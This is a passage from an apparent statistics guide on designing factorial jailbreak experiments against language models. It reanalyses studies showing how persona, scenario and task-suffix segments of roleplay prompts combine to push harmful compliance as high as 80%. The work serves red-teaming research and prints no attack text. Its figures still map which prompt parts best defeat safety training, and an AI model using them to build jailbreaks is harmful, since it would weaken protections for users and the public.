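Other levels contradict each other. A modern software engineer doesn't fit a scenario set in ancient Rome, and a rule requiring one sentence conflicts with a rule requiring numbered steps. These runs measure how the model responds to prompts that hardly anyone would send. If the contradiction makes the attack fail, the analysis shows a negative interaction, which a reader may mistake for a general fact about personas and scenarios. Segments can also depend on each other less visibly. For example, a scenario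 that mentions "your editor" suggests a journalist even in runs without the persona.

When a persona and a scenario clash, the tester can often fix this by choosing ones that make sense separately and together, or by merging the two factors into one whose levels are only the sensible combinations. Prompts that can hold only a few features at once need a different kind of design. Seven two-level factors fit in an orthogonal array of strength 2 with only eight runs, in which every pair of levels from two different factors occurs twice. The tester can therefore find every clash between two factors by reading eight prompts, but may miss clashes that involve three.

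A feature such as "sounds authoritative" can't be confined to one segment, because it depends on vocabulary, credentials and tone throughout the prompt. The tester can narrow it to something specific, such as a sentence stating a credential, and then report an effect of stated credentials, not of authority. The tester can also write every segment in two styles and switch all the segments together, but then has to check that both versions have the same content. If neither works, somebody can rate finished prompts for how authoritative they sound, but this is much weaker evidence.

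### Assigned and annotated features

A feature is assigned if the tester sets it before the trial, and annotated if somebody identifies it in an existing prompt. Annotation takes little work, and thousands of old jailbreaks are available for it. But features in existing prompts tend to occur together, since the same person who writes an elaborate persona may also write a longer scenario and stricter rules.

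Feffer and colleagues used both assigned and annotated features in one experiment. Their features describe the instructions given to an attacking model, not the prompts sent to the target model, but the design problem is the same. They took five instruction templates from real red-teaming exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each template for three risk domains (autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three granularities. Low-granularity instructions named only the domain, medium ones named a subdomain, and high ones added one specific harm.

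That gave 45 instruction sets. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automated method refined them against five target models, which made 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed, leaving 20,812 valid attacks. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Status | Success rates | Test statistic | *p* |
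|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Assigned | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | 26.36 | < 0.001 |
| Examples | Annotated | Present 21.7%, absent 14.4% | 11.31 | < 0.001 |
| Definitions of harm | Annotated | Present 15.1%, absent 18.7% | 4.14 | 0.042 |
| Length | Annotated | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 150.89 | < 0.001 |

The tests come from a mixed model, a regression that predicts success from the four properties and gives each template, risk domain and target model its own baseline. Each property's test statistic reflects how much worse the regression fits without that property.

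Examples seem to add 7.3 points and definitions seem to remove 3.6. The rewriting preserved both features, however, so all nine versions of a template either had examples or didn't. The five original templates were as follows:

| Template | Examples | Definitions | Words | Limits on the red-teamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | 169 | None |
| Meta | No | Yes | 138 | Some |
| KAIST | No | No | 73 | None |
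| Gray Swan | No | No | 159 | No destructive actions |
| UK AISI | Yes | Yes | 373 | Detailed rules |

Estimating the effect of examples means comparing the Anthropic and UK AISI templates with the other three. Those two were also the longest originals, so a column headed "more than 160 words" would be identical to the column for examples. The same is true of any other property that only those two templates share, including properties nobody has recorded. Definitions have the same problem. Only Meta's template has definitions without examples, so the effect of anything else peculiar to its wording would be mixed with the effect of definitions.

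If examples had no effect and the templates differed for unrelated reasons, the two templates with examples would still be the two most successful about one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two templates out of five. The 20,812 responses measure each template's success rate precisely, but more attacks with the same five templates would not have reduced this chance, because it depends on the number of templates.

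The mixed model's baseline for each template offers some protection, but five templates provide only four independent comparisons, and the two features use two of them. This weakness became visible when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model. The leftover variance between templates was about ten times as large, and the *p*-values rose to 0.083 for examples and 0.182 for definitions. When they removed the template baselines from the regression, both *p*-values fell below 0.001, and they concluded that the original findings had replicated.

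That conclusion looks too strong for these two features. Without template baselines, the regression treats thousands of responses as separate evidence about examples, and can attribute differences between templates to the features. The effects kept their direction, which is some evidence for them, but the second experiment started from the same five templates. The paper describes its evidence on examples and definitions as observational.

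A better design would have taken more editing but no more attacks. Each template could have had four versions, with examples only, definitions only, both, or neither. Comparing versions of the same template would then have shown the effect of adding examples or definitions. The four versions would make 5 × 4 × 9 = 180 instruction sets, and with 25 prompts per set instead of 100, the total would still be 22,500 attacks.

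Assigning a feature doesn't guarantee a clean factor either. In the autonomy domain, low granularity concerned people's control over their own decisions, while medium and high concerned copyright infringement. Going from low to medium therefore changed the subject as well as the precision. The pattern also differed between domains:

| Domain | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
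| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Because the experiment used only one subdomain per domain, it can't show whether the dip and rise for psychological harm come from precision or from the particular harms chosen. Testing several subdomains in each domain would have helped separate these two explanations.

Datasets can cause the same problem as templates. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) estimated how much frightening wording contributes to refusals. Its harmless prompts with frightening wording all came from one dataset, and its ordinary harmless prompts came from another, so the paper treats its estimate as an upper bound that partly measures the difference between the datasets. A cleaner comparison removed the trigger words from harmful prompts, which lowered one model's refusal rate from 66% to 59%. Another model refused every prompt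 in both versions, so the comparison could not reveal an effect.

### A checklist for the factor table

A manipulation check tests whether the prompts at a given level have the intended property. *HACK* (2025) asked four people to rate prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The supposedly neutral prompts averaged 2.56 and the jailbreak prompts 3.60, a clear difference. But only two of the five neutral wordings differed clearly from the jailbreak prompts when tested separately, probably because most of these comparisons had only eight ratings. A level can therefore pass the check on average while some of its wordings remain doubtful.

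Wording can affect the result even when a level's label seems precise, so testing a level with only one wording can't show whether an effect comes from the feature or from that wording. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* tried to isolate the difference between telling a model to carry out an activity and telling it to analyse one, by copying internal signals from one prompt to another. Copying them between two wordings of "analyse" also changed how often the model complied.

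Before the first trial, the tester should be able to tick off the following:

1. The table gives the exact text of every level, its place in the prompt and what "absent" removes. Each factor has the status "assigned", and features that the tester only records are in a separate list.
2. A program has confirmed that two runs differing in one factor have the same request, system message and other segments.
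3. Somebody has read a set of prompts that contains every pair of levels, looking for contradictions and for phrases that depend on a missing segment.
4. No level tells the model to comply or changes what the request asks for, unless that is the factor's stated purpose.
5. The tester has recorded the length of every prompt in tokens and chosen a filler for follow-up tests.
6. People who don't know the intended levels have rated the prompts on every factor. Adding the persona should raise their ratings for "has a persona" and leave those for "is fictional" roughly where they were. If both rise, the two factors aren't separate.
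7. Each level that contains text has at least five wordings, preferably by more than one writer. Five is a starting point, and the variation between wordings determines whether it's enough. Each wording should appear with both levels of the other factors, so that none of them belongs to a single run.
8. The wordings are final and have version numbers. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) also records a hash of its jailbreak template, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. It publishes the hash and the template's category but not the wording, so other researchers can later confirm which text it used without the paper spreading a working attack.

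## A full factorial experiment on three parts of a roleplay prompt

Three on/off factors have only eight combinations, so an experiment can test them all. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, August 2026) divided each prompt template into three segments and tested every combination. The results include an interaction among all three factors, which the invented example with a persona and a scenario could not show.

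### The eight runs

The three parts are the persona (P), the scenario (S) and the suffix with the task and output instructions (U). The four templates, which the researchers call wrappers, are an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise and a historical case study. Each run therefore has four wordings, except the bare request, which is the same for all wrappers.

The prompts used 457 harmful requests, 257 from the AdvBench benchmark and 200 from HarmBench. Three small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave one response of up to 256 tokens to each prompt. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling added no noise.

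A language model then sorted the responses into three classes: harmful compliance, refusal and "other". Harmful compliance means concrete help that materially advances a harmful aim, even if it is partial or follows a disclaimer. The attack success rate is the share of responses in this class. "Other" covers safe discussion and responses too thin to be useful. The judge model received the request and the response but not the wrapper.

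| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Other | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 8.1% | 78.0% |
| P | 17.7% | 9.0% | 73.3% |
| S | 19.3% | 16.7% | 64.0% |
| U | 26.4% | 9.0% | 64.6% |
| PS | 50.5% | 25.8% | 23.6% |
| PU | 50.9% | 8.8% | 40.3% |
| SU | 65.8% | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| PSU | 80.2% | 15.4% | 4.4% |

These rates give equal weight to every combination of model, benchmark and wrapper, which hides a large difference between the benchmarks. Averaged over the three models, the complete wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2.0% to 89.4% on AdvBench but only from 25.9% to 71.0% on HarmBench. The overall gain of 66.3 points is the average of these two gains.

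### From eight rates to seven effects

Each part has four gains, one for every setting of the other two parts, and its main effect is their average:

| Part added | To the bare request | With one other part present | With both others present | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.8 | +31.2 (S), +24.5 (U) | +14.4 | 18.5 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.8 (P), +39.4 (U) | +29.3 | 26.7 |
| Suffix | +12.5 | +33.2 (P), +46.5 (S) | +29.7 | 30.5 |

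For the persona, the calculation is (3.8 + 31.2 + 24.5 + 14.4) / 4 = 18.5 points. (Some gains differ by 0.1 from the published ones, which the researchers calculated before rounding.)

A two-factor interaction is again half the difference between two gains, but each gain is now an average over the third part. With the scenario present, the persona adds (31.2 + 14.4) / 2 = 22.80 points. Without the scenario, it adds (3.8 + 24.5) / 2 = 14.15. The three interactions are:

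- PS: (22.80 − 14.15) / 2 = 4.3 points
- PU: the persona adds 19.45 points with the suffix and 17.50 without it, so (19.45 − 17.50) / 2 = 1.0 point
- SU: the scenario adds 34.35 points with the suffix and 19.10 without it, so (34.35 − 19.10) / 2 = 7.6 points

The three-factor interaction measures how far a two-factor interaction depends on the remaining factor. Without the persona, the scenario–suffix interaction is (39.4 − 5.4) / 2 = 17.00 points. With the persona, it is (29.3 − 32.8) / 2 = −1.75. Half the difference is

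(−1.75 − 17.00) / 2 = −9.4 points.

Starting from either of the other pairs gives the same number.

The three-factor interaction is larger in magnitude than any of the two-factor interactions. Experimenters usually expect it to be smaller, and small designs rely on that assumption. Running only half of these eight combinations would have mixed some effects together, with no assurance that the unwanted ones were small.

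Grouping the runs by the number of parts helps to explain the negative sign. The average success rate is 13.9% with no parts, 21.1% with one, 55.7% with two and 80.2% with all three. The first part therefore adds 7.2 points on average, the second 34.6 and the third 24.5. The third may add less than the second partly because of the percentage scale, since a rate of 66% has less room to rise than one of 26%. An analysis in log-odds would treat the slowdown differently.

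The main effects add up to 75.7 points, but the complete wrapper gained 66.3, so the main effects aren't shares of the total gain. The difference is the three-factor interaction of −9.4 points.

Which part matters most also depends on the outcome. The suffix has the largest main effect on harmful compliance, 30.5 points against the scenario's 26.7. The same calculation on the refusal column gives the scenario the largest effect, a drop of 35.1 points against the suffix's 26.5. The difference is clearest between PS and SU, which have nearly equal refusal rates but 50.5% and 65.8% harmful compliance. Perhaps the suffix makes answers more usable because it specifies what they should contain. A developer who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the scenario increases harmful compliance more than the suffix does.

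### What one-at-a-time testing would have missed

A tester who added each part alone to the bare request would have found gains of 3.8, 5.4 and 12.5 points. Adding these gains to the bare request's 13.9% gives a predicted success rate of 35.6% for the complete wrapper, less than half of the actual 80.2%. The tester would probably have called the persona harmless, although it adds 31.2 points when a scenario is present.

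Removing one part at a time from the complete wrapper gives a better estimate of the total gain here. The losses of 14.4, 29.3 and 29.7 points add up to 73.4, and the actual gain is 66.3. But the tester would still not know that each part is weak on its own. If a developer blocked the suffix, PS would still succeed half the time, though the developer might expect little to remain.

Adding the parts one at a time doesn't settle the matter either, because the credit each part gets depends on the order. The persona adds 3.8 points if it is added first, 31.2 if it is added after the scenario but before the suffix, and 14.4 if it is added last. All three figures are correct, but each measures the effect of adding the persona to a different prompt.

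Personas that have no effect alone can also make other kinds of attack more successful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested five personas, each an ordinary personality description in the system message. Without an attack, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time, whether or not the model had a persona. Yet for 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona raised the success rate. The researchers had prepared the attacks against models without personas, so the increases didn't come from tuning an attack to a persona. Testing the personas only on bare requests would have wrongly suggested that they had no effect.

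### Interactions from the bare request and on average

Many researchers measure interactions from a baseline, which here is the bare request. The baseline version of the persona–scenario interaction asks how much PS exceeds what the two separate gains predict:

50.5 − 17.7 − 19.3 + 13.9 = 27.4 points.

The same formula gives 20.7 for persona and suffix and 34.0 for scenario and suffix. The three-factor term is whatever remains of the total gain after subtracting the three single gains and the three two-factor terms:

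66.3 − 21.7 − (27.4 + 20.7 + 34.0) = −37.5 points.

These numbers look nothing like 4.3, 1.0, 7.6 and −9.4. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Pair | Interaction with the third part absent | With the third part present | Average of the two | Half the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS | +27.4 | −10.1 | +8.65 | +4.3 |
| PU | +20.7 | −16.8 | +1.95 | +1.0 |
| SU | +34.0 | −3.5 | +15.25 | +7.6 |

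The baseline definition uses only the first column of numbers. Two parts strongly reinforce each other when the third is missing but overlap slightly when it is present, so averaging the two cases cancels much of the reinforcement. Yates's convention then halves the result. In each row, the first two numbers differ by 37.5, which is the size of the baseline three-factor term. The averaged three-factor term is a quarter of that, or 9.4.

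Both sets of numbers describe the same eight rates. Zhou and Gilmour (2024), in *$Q_B$-Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization*, proved that in a full factorial with any number of two-level factors, each baseline effect is a fixed combination of averaged ones. For example, the persona's gain on the bare request is its main effect, minus its two interactions with the absent parts, plus the three-factor interaction:

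18.5 − 4.3 − 1.0 + (−9.4) = 3.8 points.

When both other parts are present, the two-factor interactions are added, which gives 18.5 + 4.3 + 1.0 − 9.4 = 14.4. Zhou and Gilmour also showed that if all averaged interactions of some order and above are zero, the baseline interactions of those orders are zero too. The definitions can therefore give a two-factor interaction different sizes, and even different signs, but only when factors interact.

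An effect measured from the baseline and an averaged effect also differ in precision. The Duke Global Health Institute's *Dummy and Effect Coding in the Analysis of Factorial Designs* (2020) analysed a trial in which 444 people could receive a discount on a malaria test, a discount on treatment, both or neither. The test discount raised the uptake of testing by 21 points without the treatment discount and by 25 points with it, an average of 23. The two analyses fitted the data equally well, but the 21-point baseline estimate was 3.3 times its standard error and the 23-point average was 5.1 times, because the average used all four groups and the baseline comparison used only two.

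If the errors in the roleplay design's eight success rates were independent and had the same variance, a baseline two-factor interaction would have about 2.8 times the standard error of an averaged one. The baseline three-factor interaction would have four times the standard error of the averaged one, but it is also four times as large, so the evidence for it is equally strong under both definitions.

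### Choosing a definition and naming it

*Optimal factorial designs for cDNA microarray experiments* (2008), a statistics paper motivated by measurements of gene activity, recommends the baseline definition when every factor has a natural null state. A missing persona is such a state, so the definition suits a developer who wants to know the effect of adding a persona to a bare request. It is less useful to a developer who mostly sees elaborate jailbreaks, since few of those resemble the bare request. For that developer, the +14.4 from adding a persona to a prompt that already has the other two parts is more relevant than the +3.8 or the average of 18.5.

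The average is itself a choice of weights. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) treats a standard main effect as the average that weights all conditional gains equally, and a baseline effect as one that puts all the weight on the other factor's absent level. Other weights are possible. Suppose 70% of the jailbreaks a developer sees contain both a scenario and a suffix, 10% only a scenario, 10% only a suffix and 10% neither. Averaged over those backgrounds, the persona adds

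0.7 × 14.4 + 0.1 × (31.2 + 24.5 + 3.8) = 16.0 points.

A full factorial allows the tester to recalculate this whenever the mix changes, without new trials.

Published papers often don't make clear which definition they use. CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding*, a guide for researchers who test behavioural programmes, warns that two definitions of interaction are in wide use and that people rarely distinguish them. It uses "main effect" and "interaction" only for the averaged versions and calls the baseline versions first-order and higher-order effects.

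*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, the September 2026 study of programming prompts, crossed three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency, and tried each of the 27 combinations on 164 problems. On GPT-4o-mini, the bare prompt solved 73.8% of the problems, and adding a request for JSON, a structured data format, raised that by 5.5 points to 79.3%. Averaged over all personas and degrees of urgency, however, JSON lowered the rate from 78.1% to 75.4%. The sign of JSON's effect therefore depends on whether it is measured from the bare prompt or averaged over the other two factors.

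The study's three-way interaction is also measured from the baseline, but it includes the two-factor terms. For the roleplay rates, this gives 66.3 − 21.7 = +44.6 points. The same eight rates can therefore have a "three-way interaction" of −9.4, −37.5 or +44.6, depending on the definition.

Measuring everything from one baseline also makes the conclusions depend heavily on that run. All eight triple combinations on GPT-4o-mini fell short of their predictions, by 7.6 points on average. Each prediction is the sum of three single-factor rates minus twice the bare rate, so anything unusual about the bare prompt affects all eight shortfalls. If the bare prompt had scored 3.8 points too low for some incidental reason, that alone would explain the average shortfall. This is plausible because the reasoning model o3-mini solved only 59.8% with the bare prompt and between 77% and 92% with any constraint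 added, and the researchers left that model out of the interaction analysis. The roleplay gap of 44.6 points is much too large to explain this way.

### How certain the roleplay findings are

Chowdhury, Chang and Li calculated their uncertainty figures after adding a fourth model, Qwen3-14B. The results below cover all four models, so they differ somewhat from the effects above. The interactions below are also full differences, without the factor of one half that Yates used.

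| Four-model contrast | Estimate | 95% interval | Worst-case relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding S when U is present (no P) | +38.4 | +36.8 to +40.1 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Adding U when S is present (no P) | +53.7 | +51.9 to +55.4 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Adding P when S and U are present | +12.4 | +10.8 to +14.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction without P | +35.0 | +32.9 to +37.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
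| Scenario–suffix interaction with P | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The researchers calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They resampled the requests with replacement 5,000 times, keeping each request's responses together across all models, wrappers and runs, and recalculated every contrast each time. The intervals are narrow, so a different sample of similar requests would probably give similar results. They don't account for how results might change with other models or wrappers, because those stayed the same in every resample.

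The last row seems to depend a good deal on the choice of models. The three original models give −3.5 for that interaction, so Qwen3's value must be about −26 for the four-model average to be −9.2. Without the persona, the three-model figure is +34.0, and adding Qwen3 hardly changes it. The finding that scenario and suffix strongly reinforce each other without a persona is therefore more stable, at least across small models. Effects may shrink on larger ones. In a separate test, the complete red-team wrapper raised harmful compliance on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 from 2.5% to only 34.2%.

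Judge errors are a bigger problem than the sampling of requests. The judging process marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses uncertain, and 8,001 of these were labeled harmful compliance. The last column of the table shows the results when every uncertain or "other" response is given whichever label would push the contrast furthest. Either interaction can then change sign, as can the effect of adding the persona, but the two large gains stay positive.

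The worst case assumes that the judge is too strict in some runs and too lenient in others, in the combination that shifts the estimated interaction most. Without the persona, the estimate would have to fall by 35.0 points to reach zero, and the worst case allows a fall of 45.2. With the persona, it would have to rise by 9.2 points, and the worst case allows a rise of 62.7. A modest difference in the judge's errors between runs could therefore erase the negative interaction, while the positive one could survive fairly serious errors.

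There is some reason to suspect such differences. The researchers also put harmless versions of AdvBench requests into two of the wrappers. On average across the four models, a judge scored 39% of the answers to SU prompts and 26% of the answers to PSU prompts as harmful compliance. The researchers could not tell from the counts whether the models had drifted into unsafe content or the judge had misread defensive material. These figures can't correct the factorial results, which came from an earlier judging procedure. Human labels for a sample from each of the eight runs would have been more informative than the worst-case bounds, but the researchers report no representative human check of the final labels.

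The paper's most striking numbers come from another comparison, on 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests. Average refusal rates across the models and benchmarks ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for bare requests and from 0% to 10.4% for complete wrappers. For every model except Gemma, that drop includes the effect of removing the system message. The factorial experiment kept the system message fixed, so it is better evidence of the wrapper's effect.

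The two experiments also scored Gemma's answers differently. The first used a program that looked for refusal phrases but could count a long answer as a non-refusal if it also contained procedural language, while the factorial used a language model as the judge. Gemma refused 52.7% of the bare AdvBench requests in the first experiment and 98.8% in the factorial, with no system message in either. The factorial used about half as many AdvBench requests, but the difference in scoring probably explains more of the gap.

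## Choosing a smaller array and reading its aliases

Running every combination was practical for the three parts of the roleplay prompt, but it would take 128 runs for seven on/off features and 2,048 for eleven. A tester who can't write and check that many prompts has to run a subset, and the choice of subset determines which effects they can't tell apart.

### Strength and projection

Lin and Stufken write OA(*N*, *s*ᵏ, *t*) for an orthogonal array of strength *t* with *N* runs and *k* factors of *s* levels each. Strength *t* means that in any *t* columns, each of the *s*ᵗ combinations of levels appears in exactly *N*/*s*ᵗ runs.

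*N*/*s*ᵗ must be a whole number, so for on/off features the number of runs must be a multiple of 4 for strength 2, 8 for strength 3 and 16 for strength 4. A full factorial has the greatest possible strength, equal to its number of factors. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) points out that stacking copies of an array gives a longer array of the same strength. Trying the same runs on more requests therefore makes the estimates more precise but doesn't separate any more effects.

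Four of the roleplay runs form a small array of strength 2 (+ means present, − means absent):

| Run | Persona (P) | Scenario (S) | Suffix (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | + | − | − |
| S | − | + | − |
| U | − | − | + |
| PSU | + | + | + |

Any two columns contain each of the four combinations once. Strength 3 would require all eight runs.

Any *t* columns of an array of strength *t* form a full factorial for those *t* factors, possibly repeated. Lin and Stufken call this the projection property. For example, if the suffix had no effect, the four runs above would be a complete experiment on the persona and the scenario. If at most *t* features matter, the tester can estimate all their main effects and interactions without knowing beforehand which features those are. Difficulties arise when more than *t* features matter, as in the roleplay experiment, where all three did.

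### What half of the roleplay experiment would have shown

Here are the main effects, in percentage points, from all eight runs and from each half:

| Part | All eight runs | P, S, U, PSU | None, PS, PU, SU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 18.5 | 26.1 | 10.9 |
| Scenario | 26.7 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Suffix | 30.5 | 34.8 | 26.2 |

The half in the middle column gives a persona effect of (17.7 + 80.2)/2 − (19.3 + 26.4)/2 = 26.1. A tester who ran that half would conclude that the persona matters almost as much as the scenario, while one who ran the other half would conclude that it matters less than half as much. Sending more requests would not fix this, because each estimate would converge on a wrong value.

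To see where the error comes from, write each level as +1 or −1 and call the success rate of a run *y*. With all eight runs, the main effect of the persona is ¼ Σ *py*, and the interaction between scenario and suffix, with Yates's half included, is ¼ Σ *suy*. Adding them gives

P + SU = ¼ Σ (*p* + *su*)*y*.

In the runs P, S, U and PSU, *p* equals *su*, so the bracket is 2*p*. In the other four runs, *p* is the opposite of *su*, so the bracket is zero. The sum is therefore ½ Σ *py* over the first four runs, which is how a tester would estimate the persona's effect from those runs alone. That estimate equals P + SU, or 18.5 + 7.6 = 26.1. The same argument with a minus sign shows that the estimate from the other four runs is P − SU, or 10.9.

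The persona's main effect is aliased with the SU interaction. The scenario's main effect is aliased with PU, which is only 1.0 point, so either half estimates the scenario's effect about right. The suffix's main effect is aliased with PS, which is 4.3 points. Running the missing half later and averaging the two estimates would recover the correct 18.5.

The defining relation for this half is I = PSU, where I is a column of +1s, meaning that the three columns multiply to +1 in every run. A product such as PSU is called a word. Multiplying both sides by an effect gives its alias, after cancelling any letter that appears twice, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. For example, multiplying by P gives P = SU. The other half has I = −PSU, so P = −SU.

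The three-factor interaction of −9.4 points shifts the average success rate but not these main effects. The average is 35.9% in one half, 45.3% in the other and 40.6% over all eight runs.

The sign in the defining relation also determines which prompts are tested. The half with I = PSU contains the complete wrapper but no bare request, and the other half has the reverse. The tester can easily add the missing prompt as an extra run and report it separately. With only three features, though, halving the experiment saves just four combinations, which is rarely worth it.

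### Seven features in eight runs

A larger design starts from a few base columns that contain every combination, and its other columns are products of these. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes this as choosing which effects to alias. With three base columns A, B and C, the four products are D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
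| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Seven of these prompts have three features each, and the last has all seven. The last prompt is the most likely to be incoherent, so someone should read it carefully before the experiment starts.

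The four products can be rewritten as the words ABD, ACE, BCF and ABCG. Multiplying words together always produces another word, so the complete defining relation has fifteen:

I = ABD = ACE = AFG = BCF = BEG = CDG = DEF
= ABCG = ABEF = ACDF = ADEG = BCDE = BDFG = CEFG
= ABCDEFG.

Multiplying everything by A gives the aliases of A's main effect:

A = BD = CE = FG = BCG = BEF = CDF = DEG = eight interactions of four or more factors.

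A tester who compares the four runs with feature A to the four without it therefore estimates the sum of sixteen effects. Each of the other six columns also has three two-factor aliases, so the seven columns together account for all 21 two-factor interactions.

How much this matters depends on which feature goes in which column. Suppose that persona, scenario and suffix are three of seven features, with the effects they had in the roleplay experiment, and that the other four do nothing. If those three are in columns A, B and C, the array estimates their main effects correctly. But the four useless features in D, E, F and G appear to have effects of 4.3, 1.0, 7.6 and −9.4 points. These are really interactions among persona, scenario and suffix. A developer might conclude that the feature in G makes the model safer.

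If the three parts are in columns A, B and D instead, ABD is a word, and their estimates are distorted to 26.1, 27.7 and 34.8. Seven of the 35 possible sets of three columns form a word, so a tester who assigns the columns at random has a one-in-five chance of making this second error and otherwise makes the first.

### Resolutions III, IV and V

Resolution grades a design by the kinds of effect it mixes together. In a regular design, where every extra column is a product of base columns, the resolution is the length of the shortest word, which is one more than the strength.

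- Resolution III: main effects have no other main effects as aliases, but at least one has a two-factor interaction as an alias. Both halves of the roleplay experiment and the eight-run design above are of this kind.
- Resolution IV: main effects have neither main effects nor two-factor interactions as aliases. At least two two-factor interactions are aliases of each other.
- Resolution V: main effects and two-factor interactions are all separate from each other, but some two-factor interactions have three-factor interactions as aliases.

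Two designs with the same number of runs and factors can differ in resolution. Lin and Stufken illustrate aliasing with a 16-run design for seven factors in which E = AB, F = BCD and G = AD. The word ABE has three letters, so the resolution is III. Vazquez, Rother and Charles-Gonzalez (2025), in *A systematic assessment of Large Language Models*, also use 16 runs but set E = ABC, F = ABD and G = ACD. All seven words have four letters, so the resolution is IV. This second design is usually the better choice because it has higher resolution for the same number of runs. In the second design, A has the three-factor aliases BCE, BDF, CDG and EFG, while AB has the two-factor aliases CE and DF. If two designs have equal resolution, statisticians usually prefer the one with fewer words of the shortest length, a criterion called minimum aberration.

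A design's published resolution can be wrong. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) introduces resolution IV designs and then gives five factors in eight runs as an example. The best regular design of that size has resolution III, so its main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, though not with one another. Writing out the defining relation takes a few minutes and would reveal the error.

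Even a resolution V design can alias two-factor interactions with three-factor interactions. For example, a 16-run design for five features with I = ABCDE has ABC = DE. If the three roleplay parts are A, B and C, their three-factor interaction would look like an interaction of −9.4 points between D and E, even if neither D nor E had any effect.

### Twelve runs for eleven features

The number of runs in a regular two-level design is always a power of two. Eleven features don't fit in eight runs, and in 16 runs they leave four columns unused. The 12-run Plackett–Burman design has eleven columns and strength 2. In *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, Chang and Li (2026) follow an older classification in which this design is non-geometric. In geometric designs, such as the eight-run design above, two effects are either fully aliased or not aliased at all.

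The 12-run design has partial aliasing, which means that each column is correlated with the product of any two others but never equal to it. In the version that Lin and Stufken print, the product of the first two columns agrees with the third in four runs and disagrees in eight, so their correlation is (4 − 8)/12 = −1/3. For other sets of three columns it is also 1/3 or −1/3, so each estimated main effect includes plus or minus a third of every two-factor interaction that doesn't involve that factor. With eleven features, there are 45 such interactions for each main effect.

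If the roleplay parts are in the first three columns of that array, the persona's estimate is 18.5 − 7.6/3 = 15.9 points, which is much closer to the true effect than the estimate from either half of the roleplay experiment. The estimates for the scenario and the suffix are 26.4 and 29.0 points. Even if the other eight features have no effect, their estimates range from −7.4 to +3.9 points, because the interactions bias all eight. The tester then has several small false effects to explain instead of one or two larger ones.

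Partial aliasing has an advantage when only three features matter. Any three columns of this design contain all eight combinations, four of them once and four twice, so the 12 runs are enough to estimate all the effects of those three features, including their interactions. The tester still has to identify the three features first, and the partially aliased interactions make that harder.

### Features with three levels

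Some factors need three levels, such as a persona that can be absent, placed before the request, or placed after it. Taguchi's L9 array, OA(9, 3⁴, 2), fits four such factors into nine runs instead of 81. But each three-level factor takes two independent comparisons, and nine runs allow only eight. Four factors use all eight, so any interaction gets mixed into the estimates of the main effects.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* could have used nine runs for its three factors instead of 27, which would have cut the trials on each model from 4,428 to 1,476. But the study's main purpose was to find combinations whose joint effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the smaller array would have lost that result.

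Mixed arrays combine factors with different numbers of levels. Lin and Stufken print one that covers four on/off factors and one three-level factor in 12 runs, where testing every combination would take 48. That would suit the persona with three positions and four on/off features. For strength 2, the number of runs must be divisible by the product of the numbers of levels in each pair of factors. An on/off factor paired with a three-level factor requires a multiple of 6, and two three-level factors require a multiple of 9. Taguchi's L18 meets both requirements, fitting one on/off factor and up to seven three-level factors into 18 runs, where testing every combination of all eight would take 4,374. A second on/off factor would also require a multiple of 4, so the smallest possible size would double to 36. Most interactions in the L18 spread partly over several columns, as in the 12-run design.

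### Designs for five, six, seven and eleven features

This table covers on/off features. *Construction of Blocked Factorial Designs to Estimate Main Effects* (2019) lists the defining words for the larger regular designs.

| Features | Runs | Resolution | What can be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 of 32 | III | Main effects, if two-factor interactions are negligible |
| 5 | 16 of 32 | V | Main effects and all 10 two-factor interactions, if larger interactions are negligible |
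| 6 | 8 of 64 | III | Main effects, if two-factor interactions are negligible |
| 6 | 16 of 64 | IV | Main effects, if three-factor interactions are negligible; two-factor interactions only in groups of two or three |
| 6 | 32 of 64 | VI | Main effects and all 15 two-factor interactions, even if three-factor interactions exist |
| 7 | 8 of 128 | III | Main effects, if two-factor interactions are negligible |
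| 7 | 16 of 128 | IV | Main effects, if three-factor interactions are negligible; two-factor interactions only in groups of three |
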